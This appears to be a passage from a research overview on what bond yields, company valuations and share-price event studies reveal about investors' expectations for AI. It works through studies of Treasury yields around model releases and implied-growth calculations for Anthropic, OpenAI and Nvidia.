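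Traders might not be acting on long timelines either. One commenter argued that their heads "don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all", in which case prices contain no forecast of it. Others doubted that so few investors had considered such a widely publicized subject, and the argument turned to Covid. US shares began to crash on 20 February 2020, weeks after some members of the forum had started stocking up on supplies. Defenders of the market answered that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. Either way, the lag was a matter of weeks, and investors had seen that kind of event before.

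Chow and colleagues also propose borrowing at today's low rates and spending the money now, which works even if the market never comes to share the borrower's view. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at a real rate of zero expects to repay $5 on average. But few people can borrow for decades at close to the government's rate.

### Yields around model releases: the 2025 study

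Because so much else affects the level of yields, Andrews and Farboodi look at changes in yields instead. They use an *event study*, which compares price changes around news with a known date to the changes one would expect without that news. Here the news is the release of a major AI model, from which investors may learn how fast the technology is advancing.

In the July 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi studied 15 AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They compared US Treasury yields 15 trading days before each release with yields 15 trading days after, and found that yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. The decline began about seven trading days before the release and had not reversed by the end of the window. When a bond's yield falls, its price rises, so investors were paying more for long-term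 government debt around these releases. An MIT Sloan summary of the study says the reverse. For a bond that makes one payment in thirty years, a fall of 0.12 points adds about 3.5% to the price.

Bond yields move all the time, so an average change around only fifteen releases could be due to chance. To test this, Andrews and Farboodi drew random sets of dates from the same period, measured the average change in yields around them, and repeated this 5,000 times. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases have no effect and their dates are effectively random. It was 2% to 3% for Treasuries of 10 to 30 years and 14% for one-year bonds. With a window of only five days on each side of a release, no maturity had a p-value below the usual 5% threshold.

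Andrews and Farboodi also measured the average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, and found nothing unusual. They had expected large moves both up and down, as some models impressed investors and others disappointed them. Instead, yields moved by ordinary amounts but mostly downward. This pattern fits somewhat poorly with the idea that releases bring important news, and it would also appear if the releases happened to fall in periods when yields were dropping for other reasons.

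Taken at face value, the fall in yields implies, under the standard theory, that the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of "doom" or "bliss" by 0.132 percentage points, or lowered expected annual growth by 0.066 points (if θ is 2), or some mixture of the two. Andrews and Farboodi read this as investors taking AI seriously while becoming more pessimistic about its effect on growth, or giving less weight to extreme outcomes. But Björkegren calculates that, added together, the effects of the 2023–24 releases would have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, which is hard to believe.

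### The 2026 version

By July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi had extended the study to 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They dropped DeepSeek from the main sample and added a longer window of 30 trading days on each side of each release. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025, so a typical trading day that year falls inside three or four of the longer windows. They therefore treat each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of every release whose window includes that day.

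Yields still fell, by more than 0.1 points at some maturities. The evidence for releases as a whole is moderate and depends on the window and the test. One test again uses random dates, now drawn separately within each year because releases became more frequent. Another keeps the real dates and shifts the record of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction, which preserves any clustering of model releases. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the p-values for the 15-day window are 3.9% on the random-date test and 8.0% on the shift test. For the 30-day window, they are 13.2% and 15.0%.

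The results are stronger when the releases are divided by how forecasts of AI progress changed around them. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines its users' predictions of when the first general AI system will be announced. The median date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 where the date moved earlier. For these, the random-date test gives corrected p-values of 0.7% for the shorter window and 4.0% for the longer one, and the sliding test gives 3.0% and 12.0%. Around the other 13, changes in yields were indistinguishable from chance.

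Over the 15-day window, yields also tended to fall more when a release brought the Metaculus date forward by more, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for 20-year Treasuries (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Over the 30-day window the correlation drops to 0.17, which could easily be chance.

Andrews and Farboodi checked many other ways the finding could be wrong. GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, but leaving out that date, or any other single date, changes little. Leaving out certain pairs or trios of dates, however, removes the statistical significance. When the 17 "faster" releases are split into three periods (up to the end of 2023, 2024, and 2025), yields fall overall in each. The 2025 result is the most reassuring because the original study contained no data from that year.

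The timing is harder to explain. In the new version, yields begin to fall 10 to 15 trading days (two to three weeks) before a release. Outsiders sometimes get early access. The AI evaluation organisation METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. But leaks could explain the whole pattern only if bond investors regularly learned about new models well over a week before a release.

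Another puzzle is that yields did not rise around the 13 releases that pushed the forecast date back. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these were mildly good news. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases, compared with 1.3 points around the 17. But that probability was already above 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room to rise, so this evidence comes almost entirely from a few early releases.

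### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in these samples are *closed*, meaning customers can use them only through the company that made them. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, modify and run it. Björkegren repeated the event study with 23 open and 24 closed models released between late 2022 and 2025.

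Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models, much as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open models. Across all 47 models, the effect was close to zero. Yields on inflation-protected bonds showed the same pattern, but the gap between open and closed releases was only 0.15 to 0.18 points, compared with 0.27 to 0.30 for ordinary Treasuries. A good part of the gap in ordinary Treasury yields therefore seems to come from expected inflation.

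The rise in yields around open releases is the less certain part of the result, because in some of Björkegren's tests it is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. The gap between open and closed releases is more robust. Björkegren also tested whether the gap could be explained by a model's quality, its distance from the best model available, or (among open models) whether a Chinese company made it. None of these explained the gap, and neither did the direction of the Metaculus forecast. That last result is in some tension with Andrews and Farboodi's later finding that the forecast matters a great deal. However, the samples differ, and if open and closed releases do have opposite effects, mixing them could hide the forecast's influence. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, mostly open models, yields still fell around the "faster" releases, but the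 result was less statistically significant.

If the pattern is real, AI becoming more capable would not easily explain it alone, since open and closed models use much the same technology.

### Which explanations fit

The table compares what each explanation predicts for yields after good news about AI progress with what the two studies found.

| Good AI news leads investors to expect | Predicted yields | Fit with the evidence |
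|---|---|---|
| Faster growth that most people share | Rise | Wrong direction for closed models, right for open ones |
| A higher risk of extinction | Rise | Wrong direction for closed models |
| More uncertainty about growth | Fall, most for distant years | Right direction, but distant years show no extra fall |
| Slower growth | Fall | Right direction, but implausibly large |
| Gains that go mainly to wealthy shareholders | Fall | Right direction, and could fit the open–closed gap |
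| Healthier public finances | Fall | Right direction, but little sign of it in default insurance |
| More business borrowing to invest in AI | Rise | Wrong direction for closed models, right for open ones |

A lower chance of extinction or limitless wealth would also reduce yields, but Andrews and Farboodi show that it cannot fully explain the fall around model releases. If either outcome occurred within fifteen years, the payments from an ordinary Treasury and an inflation-protected one maturing then would both be worthless to their owners. A change in the chance of such an outcome should therefore move the two prices by the same proportion. Around model releases, long-maturity ordinary Treasuries gained more than inflation-protected ones, so investors must also have revised their expectations about less extreme futures, including future inflation.

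A fall in expected growth would move yields in the observed direction, and AI could conceivably cause one by replacing workers without making the economy much more productive. But the newer estimate of 0.049 percentage points per release adds up to 1.47 points over 30 releases. That would remove most of a normal 2% growth rate, during a period when forecasts of AI progress were mostly becoming more optimistic.

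Explanations based on who gets the gains avoid this problem. Yields can fall as growth rises if the people who set bond prices expect to be poorer, or if the newly rich save much of their gains. Either could account for the difference between closed models, whose profits go to a few companies, and open ones, which may spread the benefits more widely. However, Maresca's model predicts effects on yields that are "negative and muted", according to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, and repeated falls of a tenth of a point are not obviously muted. One might also expect AI shares to rise around closed releases if those releases were shifting wealth to shareholders, but Nvidia's showed no consistent reaction in Andrews and Farboodi's data.

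Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose the public-finance explanation, in which faster growth would bring in more tax revenue and make it easier for the US government to repay its debts. Lenders would then accept a lower yield because their risk was smaller, even if their view of the ordinary real interest rate had not changed. For example, if investors had been demanding an extra 0.5 percentage points for that risk, AI news that cut this premium by a fifth would lower yields by 0.1 points, about the size of the observed fall.

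This account also has implications outside the Treasury market. *Credit default swaps* are contracts that insure a lender against default, so they should get cheaper when government debt becomes safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of five-year insurance on US debt, although five-year yields fell. If the government had become safer but companies had not, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should also have widened around the "faster" releases. It narrowed slightly, and widened around the "slower" ones. This second test is weaker than the first, because good AI news might also make companies safer, which would hide the effect.

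A government can also reduce the real value of its debts through inflation, which default insurance does not cover. Less fear of inflation would lower yields on ordinary Treasuries but should have little effect on yields on inflation-protected Treasuries, which also fell. Open models would still need a separate explanation. Yields appear to rise when open models are released, even though the growth they bring would raise tax revenue just as growth from closed models would.

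## Company valuations: calculating the growth that a price implies

Bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy, so they are a poor guide to how much investors expect AI companies to earn. To estimate this, analysts usually start from a company's market value and calculate its *implied growth*, the growth in revenue or profit that would justify that value under stated assumptions. The calculation is short, but the result depends heavily on those assumptions.

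### The calculation for Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. That price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). This valuation is *fully diluted*, meaning it includes shares that Anthropic owes under options and staff stock plans. Asianet Newsable's *‘Dean Of Valuation’ Aswath Damodaran Trims His Anthropic IPO View* reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was roughly $17 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate.

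Suppose an investor buys at the offer price and plans to sell in five years. To work out how much revenue Anthropic will need by then, we have to assume three things: the yearly return the investor demands (12%), the price the next buyer will pay as a multiple of yearly profit (25), and the share of revenue that Anthropic keeps as profit (25%). Then:

1. To return 12% a year, Anthropic must be worth $1.5 trillion × 1.12⁵, or $2.64 trillion, after five years.
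2. At 25 times profit, it needs a yearly profit of $106 billion.
3. At a 25% margin, it needs revenue of $423 billion.
4. Going from $68 billion to $423 billion in five years takes growth of 44% a year.

In symbols, the revenue needed is

R = P(1 + r)ᵀ / (M × m)

where P is today's value, r the discount rate, T the number of years, M the profit multiple and m the margin.

Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so growth could slow a great deal and still average 44% a year. But growth had already slowed, from 132% in the first quarter and 144% in the second. Anthropic expects $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028, according to unnamed sources in Wang's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*. Steady growth of 44% would produce only about $135 billion that year. If Anthropic meets its forecast, growth of about 28% a year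 after that would be enough. But Anthropic has a reason to make an optimistic forecast, because it is about to sell shares.

### How much the assumptions matter

The table changes the assumptions one at a time, and then all together. The price is $1.5 trillion in every row.

| Discount rate | Profit multiple | Margin | Revenue needed in five years | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 25 | 25% | $423 billion | 44% |
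| 10% | 25 | 25% | $387 billion | 42% |
| 12% | 35 | 25% | $302 billion | 35% |
| 12% | 25 | 35% | $302 billion | 35% |
| 10% | 35 | 35% | $197 billion | 24% |
| 15% | 20 | 20% | $754 billion | 62% |

The last two rows differ almost fourfold in revenue, and none of their assumptions is absurd. An observer can't tell from the price alone whether investors expect 24% growth and accept a 10% return, or expect 62% growth and demand a 15% return.

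The discount rate has the smallest effect in the table only because the multiple is held fixed. Whoever buys the shares in year five will also discount future profits, so a lower rate usually goes with a higher multiple.

The multiple also implies a forecast of growth after year five. If Anthropic paid out all its profit from year five onwards and investors still wanted 12% a year, a price of 25 times profit would make sense only if profits then grew by nearly 8% a year forever. No company can outgrow the economy forever, so the buyer in year five would have to expect another long stretch of fast growth before a slowdown. The five-year calculation therefore depends on assumptions about growth over several decades.

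### What the calculation leaves out

**New shares.** AI companies pay staff partly in shares, and each new share reduces existing holders' portion of the company. If Anthropic's share count rises by 3% a year without bringing in any cash, the company must be worth 16% more in year five to give today's buyer the same return. That raises the revenue needed to about $490 billion, or 48% growth a year.

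**Early losses and capital spending.** The calculation uses only profit in year five, so it ignores any money that Anthropic loses or invests before then. Mint reports that analysts at Goldman Sachs, one of the banks that led the share sale, expect Anthropic to take until 2030 to generate positive cash flow over a full year. Early losses can greatly increase the revenue needed to justify a valuation. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, estimates that OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion of revenue in ten years to justify the $852 billion valuation of its March 2026 funding round, assuming it roughly breaks even over the first five years. Assuming instead the $278 billion cash deficit that OpenAI reportedly projects for 2026 to 2030 raises the requirement to $1.63 trillion.

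**Cash and commitments.** Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, and raised another $107 billion when it listed. Buyers of the shares are paying partly for that money, so the business itself needs less revenue to justify the price. Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion, with some commitments running as late as 2045. An analyst can count these payments as a debt or subtract them from each year's profit, but doing both would count them twice.

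### Comparison with the whole economy

Growth of 44% a year is very fast for a company of this size, but it would be barely noticeable in the growth of the economy. The $423 billion in the main example is 1.4% of US GDP, which is about $30 trillion. Anthropic claims that its potential market is equally large, according to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026).

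If the US economy grew by 30% a year, the rate that Chow and colleagues treat as transformative, GDP would rise by $81 trillion over five years, to $111 trillion. Anthropic's revenue would rise by $355 billion, less than half a percent of the increase in GDP. Even ordinary growth of 2% a year would add about $3.1 trillion to GDP over the same period, nearly nine times the increase in Anthropic's revenue.

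Revenue is also a rough measure of economic effect. Anthropic could earn a lot by doing existing work slightly more cheaply, which would add little to growth. Revenue can understate the effect too. If customers pay $60 for something worth $1,000 to them, AI could transform the economy while its developers earn fairly modest sums.

So a successful but ordinary product could easily justify a price of $1.5 trillion. The price is also consistent with much larger expectations. Investors may doubt that Anthropic would keep the gains, or they may discount them heavily because faster growth across the economy raises interest rates and can lower the value of the whole market.

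### Why a price does not reveal a timeline

Implied growth is a single number, but investors usually have several outcomes in mind. Suppose they see a 10% chance that Anthropic is worth $10 trillion and a 90% chance that it is worth $0.5 trillion, both in today's money. If they care only about the average, they will pay

0.1 × $10 trillion + 0.9 × $0.5 trillion = $1.45 trillion

These investors would pay the same for a company that was certain to be worth $1.45 trillion. With the earlier 12% discount rate, multiple of 25 and 25% margin, the certain company needs to grow by 43% a year. The uncertain company would grow by about 16% a year in the likely case, reaching $141 billion of revenue, and by about 111% a year in the unlikely case, reaching $2.8 trillion. An analyst would calculate 43% for both companies, even though investors in the uncertain one think its growth won't be near 43%.

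Over two thirds of the uncertain company's value comes from an outcome that investors think has a 10% chance. That chance can't be calculated from the price alone. If the company is otherwise worth $0.5 trillion, a 5% chance of $19.5 trillion or a 20% chance of $5.25 trillion would also give a price of $1.45 trillion.

We also can't tell from the price when investors think the breakthrough would come, because a larger payoff later can justify the same price as a smaller one sooner. At a 12% discount rate, $10 trillion today is equivalent to $17.6 trillion in five years or $31 trillion in ten.

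Wayne Chang made a similar point about Nvidia in a 2024 comment on *The market plausibly expects AI software to create trillions of dollars*, a forum post that used Nvidia's share price to estimate expected AI revenue. He wrote that the price was consistent with either rapid growth to $180 billion of revenue by 2027 or slower growth that lasted longer. Nvidia grew much faster than either. *Jensen Huang Said Compute Equals Revenue* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that by May 2026 analysts expected revenue of $391 billion in the financial year ending in January 2027. That alone doesn't prove that investors in 2024 were too pessimistic, because the price may already have included a small chance of growth that fast.

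Managers can also change course as they learn. They might fund a drug-research programme for two years, then expand it if it goes well or close it to limit the loss if it doesn't. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (2026) objects that a single growth rate combines the odds of reaching each milestone and the value of being able to stop or expand into "one opaque number". Anthropic's long-term compute commitments make this flexibility less valuable, because the company has to pay for much of the capacity even if its plans change.

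### How uncertainty about growth raises a price

In the two-outcome example, uncertainty left the average value unchanged, but uncertainty about a company's long-run growth *rate* can raise it, because growth compounds.

Under the same formula as before, P/D = 1/(r − g), a share costs 14.3 times its dividend if the discount rate r is 12% and dividend growth g is certain to be 5%. If growth is instead equally likely to be 0% or 10%, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth 8.3 times its dividend in the first case and 50 times in the second, for an average of 29.2. The price is about twice as high, although investors expect the same growth on average, because high growth compounds for decades while low growth can't push the share's value below zero.

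Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, use this effect to question the usual account of the dot-com boom. The Nasdaq index peaked at 5,049 on 10 March 2000 and stood at 1,114 in October 2002. Ofek and Richardson had worked backwards from internet companies' prices and concluded that earnings would have to grow at implausible rates to justify them. Pastor and Veronesi reply that this calculation treats the growth rate as known. At a 20% discount rate, a share that costs 50 times its dividend needs growth of 18% a year if investors are sure of the rate. If they think all rates within about seven percentage points of an average are equally likely, that average needs to be only 13.06%.

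That example is more extreme than it looks, because its range of growth rates extends to just below 20%, the rate at which the formula gives the share an infinite value. The chance of growth above 18% is roughly one in seven, but those cases account for nearly three quarters of the price.

Pastor and Veronesi's full model avoids infinite prices and doesn't rely on dividends, which many technology companies never paid. It explains the ratio of a company's market value to its *book value*, the value of the shareholders' stake as recorded in its accounts. For the Nasdaq, this ratio was 8.55 at the peak. They assume that Nasdaq companies will earn unusually high profits until new competition eliminates those profits, which they expect to take 20 years. In one of the cases they consider plausible, the equity premium is 3% and Nasdaq companies are expected to earn 3 percentage points a year more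 on their book value than other companies.

If investors know that profitability advantage exactly, the model gives a ratio of 4.87. Uncertainty with a standard deviation of 3 points raises the ratio to 7.41, and 3.38 points reproduces the actual ratio of 8.55. Uncertainty raises the ratio most when the equity premium is low, because distant profits, which are the most uncertain, then make up more of the price.

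Anyone can make a model fit by choosing the right amount of uncertainty, so Pastor and Veronesi check whether an uncertainty of 3.38 points is reasonable. When investors are unsure about long-run profits, they revise their estimates more after each piece of news, and prices swing more. The model predicts swings of about 47% a year at that level of uncertainty and 25% with none. Actual swings were 41% in March 2000 and averaged 47% over the year. They conclude that the Nasdaq was "not necessarily" a bubble.

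The check is helpful but inconclusive. Traders who chase rising prices could also cause large swings, and Pastor and Veronesi don't claim that investors were fully rational. The model also fits some companies poorly. With the same profit expectations that work for Yahoo and Cisco, it can explain the prices of Amazon and the travel site Priceline only if uncertainty was so high that their shares should have swung by 147% and 192% a year. Pastor and Veronesi consider this implausible.

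By this argument, a reverse calculation with a single growth rate tends to overstate the average growth rate that investors expect from AI companies. In the two-outcome example for Anthropic, the two growth rates average about 25% a year, far below the calculated 43%, even though the average revenue in year five is the same as it would be with 43% growth.

It also affects how we should interpret a later fall in valuations. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) uses this line of research to predict that prices of AI shares will fall relative to profits as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. On this view, the ratio would fall even if AI turned out about as well as investors had hoped on average.

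All this concerns uncertainty about particular companies, which investors can reduce by owning shares in many of them. Uncertainty about the whole economy also changes the discount rate, and it can raise or lower share prices.

### Published calculations for Anthropic and OpenAI

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, published a valuation of Anthropic two days after the company filed its *prospectus*, the document describing its business and finances to potential buyers of its shares. He forecast revenue to estimate the company's value, but we can also read his estimate in reverse, as a list of conditions that would justify the price.

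He valued the shares at $1.475 trillion in all. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out the main assumptions:

- **Revenue** approaches $1 trillion by 2036. No company has yet reached that level, and Amazon and Walmart are at around $700 billion to $750 billion.
- **The operating margin** reaches 27.5%. Damodaran starts from 32.5%, by assuming that three quarters of sales come from expensive leading models with 40% margins and the rest from cheap ones with 10% margins, and then lowers the result to allow for regulation.
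- **Investment** of $1 brings in $3 of extra revenue.
- **The discount rate** is 9.74%.
- **The chance of failure** is 10%, and failure would destroy half the company's value.

Damodaran also gave a worst and a best case, which Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* describes. In the worst case, revenue reaches only $200 billion, margins fall towards those of cheap models, and computing stays expensive. The shares are then valued at minus $373 billion, meaning the company would not survive. In the best case, with $1.5 trillion of revenue, a 40% margin, cheaper computing and a discount rate of 7.79%, they are worth $4.04 trillion.

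Damodaran lowered his main estimate slightly after the third-quarter results, and then to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share, after allowing for higher computing costs and more regulation. By then he was counting Anthropic's compute leases as nearly $500 billion of debt, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*. The offer price of $83 was about 8% above his estimate, and the shares ended their first day 17% above the offer. His best and worst cases are so far apart that gaps of this size are weak evidence that investors are more optimistic about AI than he is.

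His $1 trillion fits the same growth path as the $423 billion in the five-year example, though it looks much more demanding. Revenue that grows by 44% a year to $423 billion in 2031, and then by 19% a year, reaches $1 trillion in 2036. A buyer who pays 25 times profit in 2031 is already counting on something like that 19% growth in the years that follow.

Peterson calculates the growth implied by the prices of OpenAI's and Anthropic's funding rounds in March and May 2026. He assumes that revenue grows at a constant rate for ten years, after which cash flow grows by 2% a year. The *cash margin*, the share of revenue left after operating costs, taxes and investment, starts at −10% and rises steadily to its long-run level. He then finds the revenue in year ten that makes the discounted cash flows add up to the price.

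The table compares his results for Anthropic with the other two calculations.

| Calculation | Value to justify | Discount rate | Long-run margin | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year example | $1.5 trillion | 12% | 25% of revenue as profit | $423 billion in five years |
| Damodaran, first estimate | $1.475 trillion | 9.74% | 27.5%, before tax and investment | $1 trillion by 2036 |
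| Peterson, main case | $965 billion | 15% | 25%, after tax and investment | $1.47 trillion in ten years |
| Peterson, easier case | $965 billion | 10% | 40%, after tax and investment | $386 billion in ten years |

Peterson's main case requires the most revenue but justifies the lowest value. This is because it uses a 15% discount rate and assumes that growth drops to 2% after year ten, so the company is then worth only about 8 times its yearly cash flow. If the five-year example used 8 times profit instead of 25, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 81% a year, to $1.32 trillion.

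The discount rate explains much of the gap with Damodaran too. When Peterson lowers the rate to 10% but keeps the 25% margin, Anthropic needs $638 billion in revenue to justify a $965 billion valuation. Scaling that revenue up to the $1.475 trillion valuation Damodaran uses gives just under $1 trillion, almost the same as his forecast. The match is partly luck, because they define margins and treat compute contracts differently. But it suggests that they disagree more about the return investors demand than about how AI companies make money.

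Even in Peterson's main case, about three quarters of the value comes from cash flows after year ten. Halving the value of those cash flows raises the revenue needed by about 63%, while doubling the starting revenue lowers it by only 2% to 3%. Strong quarterly results should therefore matter to investors mainly as evidence about later years.

Adding the two companies' required revenues makes the assumptions easier to judge. In the main case, OpenAI and Anthropic together need $2.79 trillion in revenue in 2036. If customers worldwide spend $5 trillion on AI software and services that year, about the market size Damodaran has in mind, the two companies must collect 56% of it. In the easier case, they need $733 billion, or about 15%. If the market is only $2 trillion, the main case would require them to collect more than all customers spend.

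Prices in private funding rounds may also overstate what the companies were worth. Investors usually receive preferred shares, which give them extra protection if the company does badly, but the headline valuation treats all shares as equally valuable. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* puts the average overstatement at roughly 48%. Peterson tests a smaller correction, cutting the price by a quarter. Anthropic then needs $1.09 trillion of revenue in his main case.

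### Nvidia and the wider AI sector

Estimates for chipmakers and for the whole sector must also convert one company's revenue into total spending on AI. *How many GPUs are markets expecting* tries to infer future production of AI chips from Nvidia's market value. In its low scenario Nvidia keeps 90% of the market, and in its high scenario Nvidia's share falls to 20% by 2035. If Nvidia's chip sales were the same in both, the total market would be four and a half times as large in the high scenario. Investors who expect Nvidia to face strong competition could therefore value it as highly as those who expect it to remain dominant, provided they also expect a much larger market for AI chips.

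Large listed companies need much less growth to justify their prices than Anthropic does, because they already make large profits. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) examines 30 US companies that AI strongly affects. In October 2025 their shares typically cost 31 times the next year's expected earnings, compared with 19 times for the S&P 500 index of large US companies. If the AI companies' ratio fell to 19 over five years, their earnings would have to grow about 10% a year faster than the index's to give investors the same return, ignoring dividends.

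The Bank of England staff note that Bank of Italy staff found such valuations justifiable if the forecast earnings growth arrived. This is weak support for the valuations, since almost any price is justifiable if a high enough forecast comes true. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the forecasts highly uncertain and says they depend on building the infrastructure, continued access to finance and how fast the rest of the economy adopts AI.

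Lichtenberg (2025), in *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*, reports that Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang of Goldman Sachs estimated the present value of the extra income that generative AI would bring to owners of capital in the United States. Their main estimate was $8 trillion, within a range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. The value of companies involved in AI or close to it had risen by more than $19 trillion, the top of that range, since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

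The comparison probably exaggerates how much investors expected from AI, because companies such as Microsoft and Amazon have large older businesses that also became more valuable over those three years, and they earn money outside the United States. But Wilson and Chang found that chip companies and private AI developers, whose gains are more plausibly due to AI, alone gained more than $8 trillion.

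They suggest two ways investors might pay too much in total even if each price looks sensible. First, investors might assume that every likely winner will win. If three rival developers are each priced as though they will take half the market, at least one price must be too high. Second, investors might assume that high early profits will last, although competition usually reduces them.

Adding up implied *revenue* across the sector can also count the same dollar several times. A customer pays Anthropic, Anthropic pays a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company pays Nvidia for chips. Profits don't overlap like this, so they are safer to add up. With the 12% discount rate and the multiple of 25 from the Anthropic example, a $19 trillion rise in value requires about $1.3 trillion of extra yearly profit after five years, or about 4.5% of today's US GDP. Even with that much extra profit,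 economic growth could be far from explosive.

Some widely quoted revenue targets are calculated without using share prices. The consultancy Bain started from the cost of equipment and estimated that the computing power needed to meet AI demand in 2030 would take $2 trillion of yearly revenue to finance, and that the world would fall $800 billion short, according to TechCentral.ie's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble*. Investors who think the industry will miss that target may already have lowered what they will pay for the shares.

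## Share-price reactions to AI news

A change in a share price over the day or two after AI news is easier to interpret than the price itself, because most of investors' long-term expectations stay the same over that time. Event studies of shares, unlike those of government bonds, can also compare companies, which gives some idea of which ones investors expect to gain or lose from an AI advance.

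### How to measure a reaction

On 27 January 2025, investors sold Nvidia's shares because of R1, a cheap model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The shares closed at $118.51, down 16.9% from $142.62 on the previous trading day, according to *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History* (Athrappully, 2025). But the whole market fell that day, so some of Nvidia's fall might have happened without R1.

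To estimate how a share would have moved without the news, event studies usually rely on the *market model*:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β (beta) is the percentage by which the share typically moves when the market moves 1%, and α (alpha) is the share's average return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from past prices. *Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures* (2025), for example, uses 250 days of prices. The *abnormal return* is the actual return minus the expected return.

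The S&P 500 fell 1.5% on 27 January. If we take β = 2 and α = 0 for Nvidia, as round numbers for illustration, its expected return was −3.0%, and

abnormal return = −16.9% − (−3.0%) = −13.9%

About $490 billion of the $594 billion that Nvidia lost in market value was abnormal. Some studies, such as *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), skip the estimation and subtract the market's return, which would give Nvidia an abnormal return of −15.4%. Nvidia made up about 7% of the S&P 500, so its fall caused most of the index's. The other companies in the index lost only about 0.3% on average, and Nvidia's abnormal return relative to them was about −16%.

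Researchers must also choose a *window*, the days over which they add up abnormal returns. News that comes out after the market closes belongs to the next trading day. If the news leaked earlier, a one-day window misses part of the reaction. Björkegren notes that a prediction market on which week OpenAI would release GPT-5 began to move on 3 August 2025, four days before the release.

A longer window captures price moves from news that leaked before the announcement, but it also adds noise. If a share's abnormal returns usually vary by about 3 percentage points a day, a 14% fall in one day is far outside the normal range. Over 31 trading days, the normal variation is about 17 points (3 × √31), so the same fall would be within the normal range. Björkegren uses a 31-day window and finds hints that shares in AI-related US technology companies do worse around open-weight releases than around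 closed ones, but considers the results too noisy to support much of a conclusion.

Other news can also arrive in the window, and the market model removes only the part that affects companies in line with their betas. A harder problem is that people often pick events because the price moved. There are AI announcements almost every day, so anyone who starts from a large fall in a share price can find one to blame. The DeepSeek, Oracle and software episodes discussed below became famous because prices moved so much, so they don't show how investors usually react to AI news.

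### ChatGPT and the companies whose work it could do

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) examines whether, after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, investors valued a company more if AI could do more of its employees' work.

Eisfeldt and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to classify 19,265 job tasks from a database of US occupations by whether ChatGPT, or a tool built on it, could halve the time needed without reducing quality. They turned these classifications into scores for occupations, then used online employee profiles to calculate a score for each listed company. They sorted the companies into five groups by score and compared the highest group with the lowest.

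In the two weeks after the release, the most exposed group earned 0.44 percentage points a day more than the least exposed, or nearly 5% in total. In the 2024 version of the paper, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues test whether this gap arose because the exposed companies sell AI products. The gap remains when they compare companies within the same industry, leave out the technology sector, or control for four measures of how much a company's products benefit from AI.

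They conclude that investors expected AI to replace labour and so cut costs. After ChatGPT's release, occupations more exposed to AI had fewer job postings and lower relative wages, especially where AI could do the core tasks of the job. Analysts also raised their profit forecasts for more exposed companies but not their revenue forecasts, which fits lower costs better than higher sales.

The main weakness of the share-price evidence is that it all comes from one fortnight. Companies with similar staff tend to rise and fall together, so thousands of shares provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. On the day ChatGPT came out, the chair of the Federal Reserve also signalled slower interest rate rises, which helped companies whose profits lie far in the future. Eisfeldt and colleagues adjust for several common influences on share returns, which probably removes some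 of that effect, but perhaps not all.

By the end of March 2023 the gap had grown to over 9%, which Eisfeldt and colleagues attribute to investors taking time to absorb the news. But GPT-4 was also released in that period, so some of the later gain could be a response to new information.

The study can't show whether investors expected faster growth overall, because market-adjusted returns leave out the movement of the whole market, where such an expectation would appear. The 5% is a gap between two groups of companies, and it would be the same if ChatGPT had also raised or lowered the value of every company by 10%.

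### Studies of many releases

Studying many releases reduces the risk that one unrelated event explains the result. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, use data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to over 400 AI models, to measure whether each company's shares tend to rise in weeks when AI use grows quickly. Around major releases by leading developers, shares with the strongest link to AI use outperformed those with the weakest by 1.7% over five days. The reaction to other releases was smaller.

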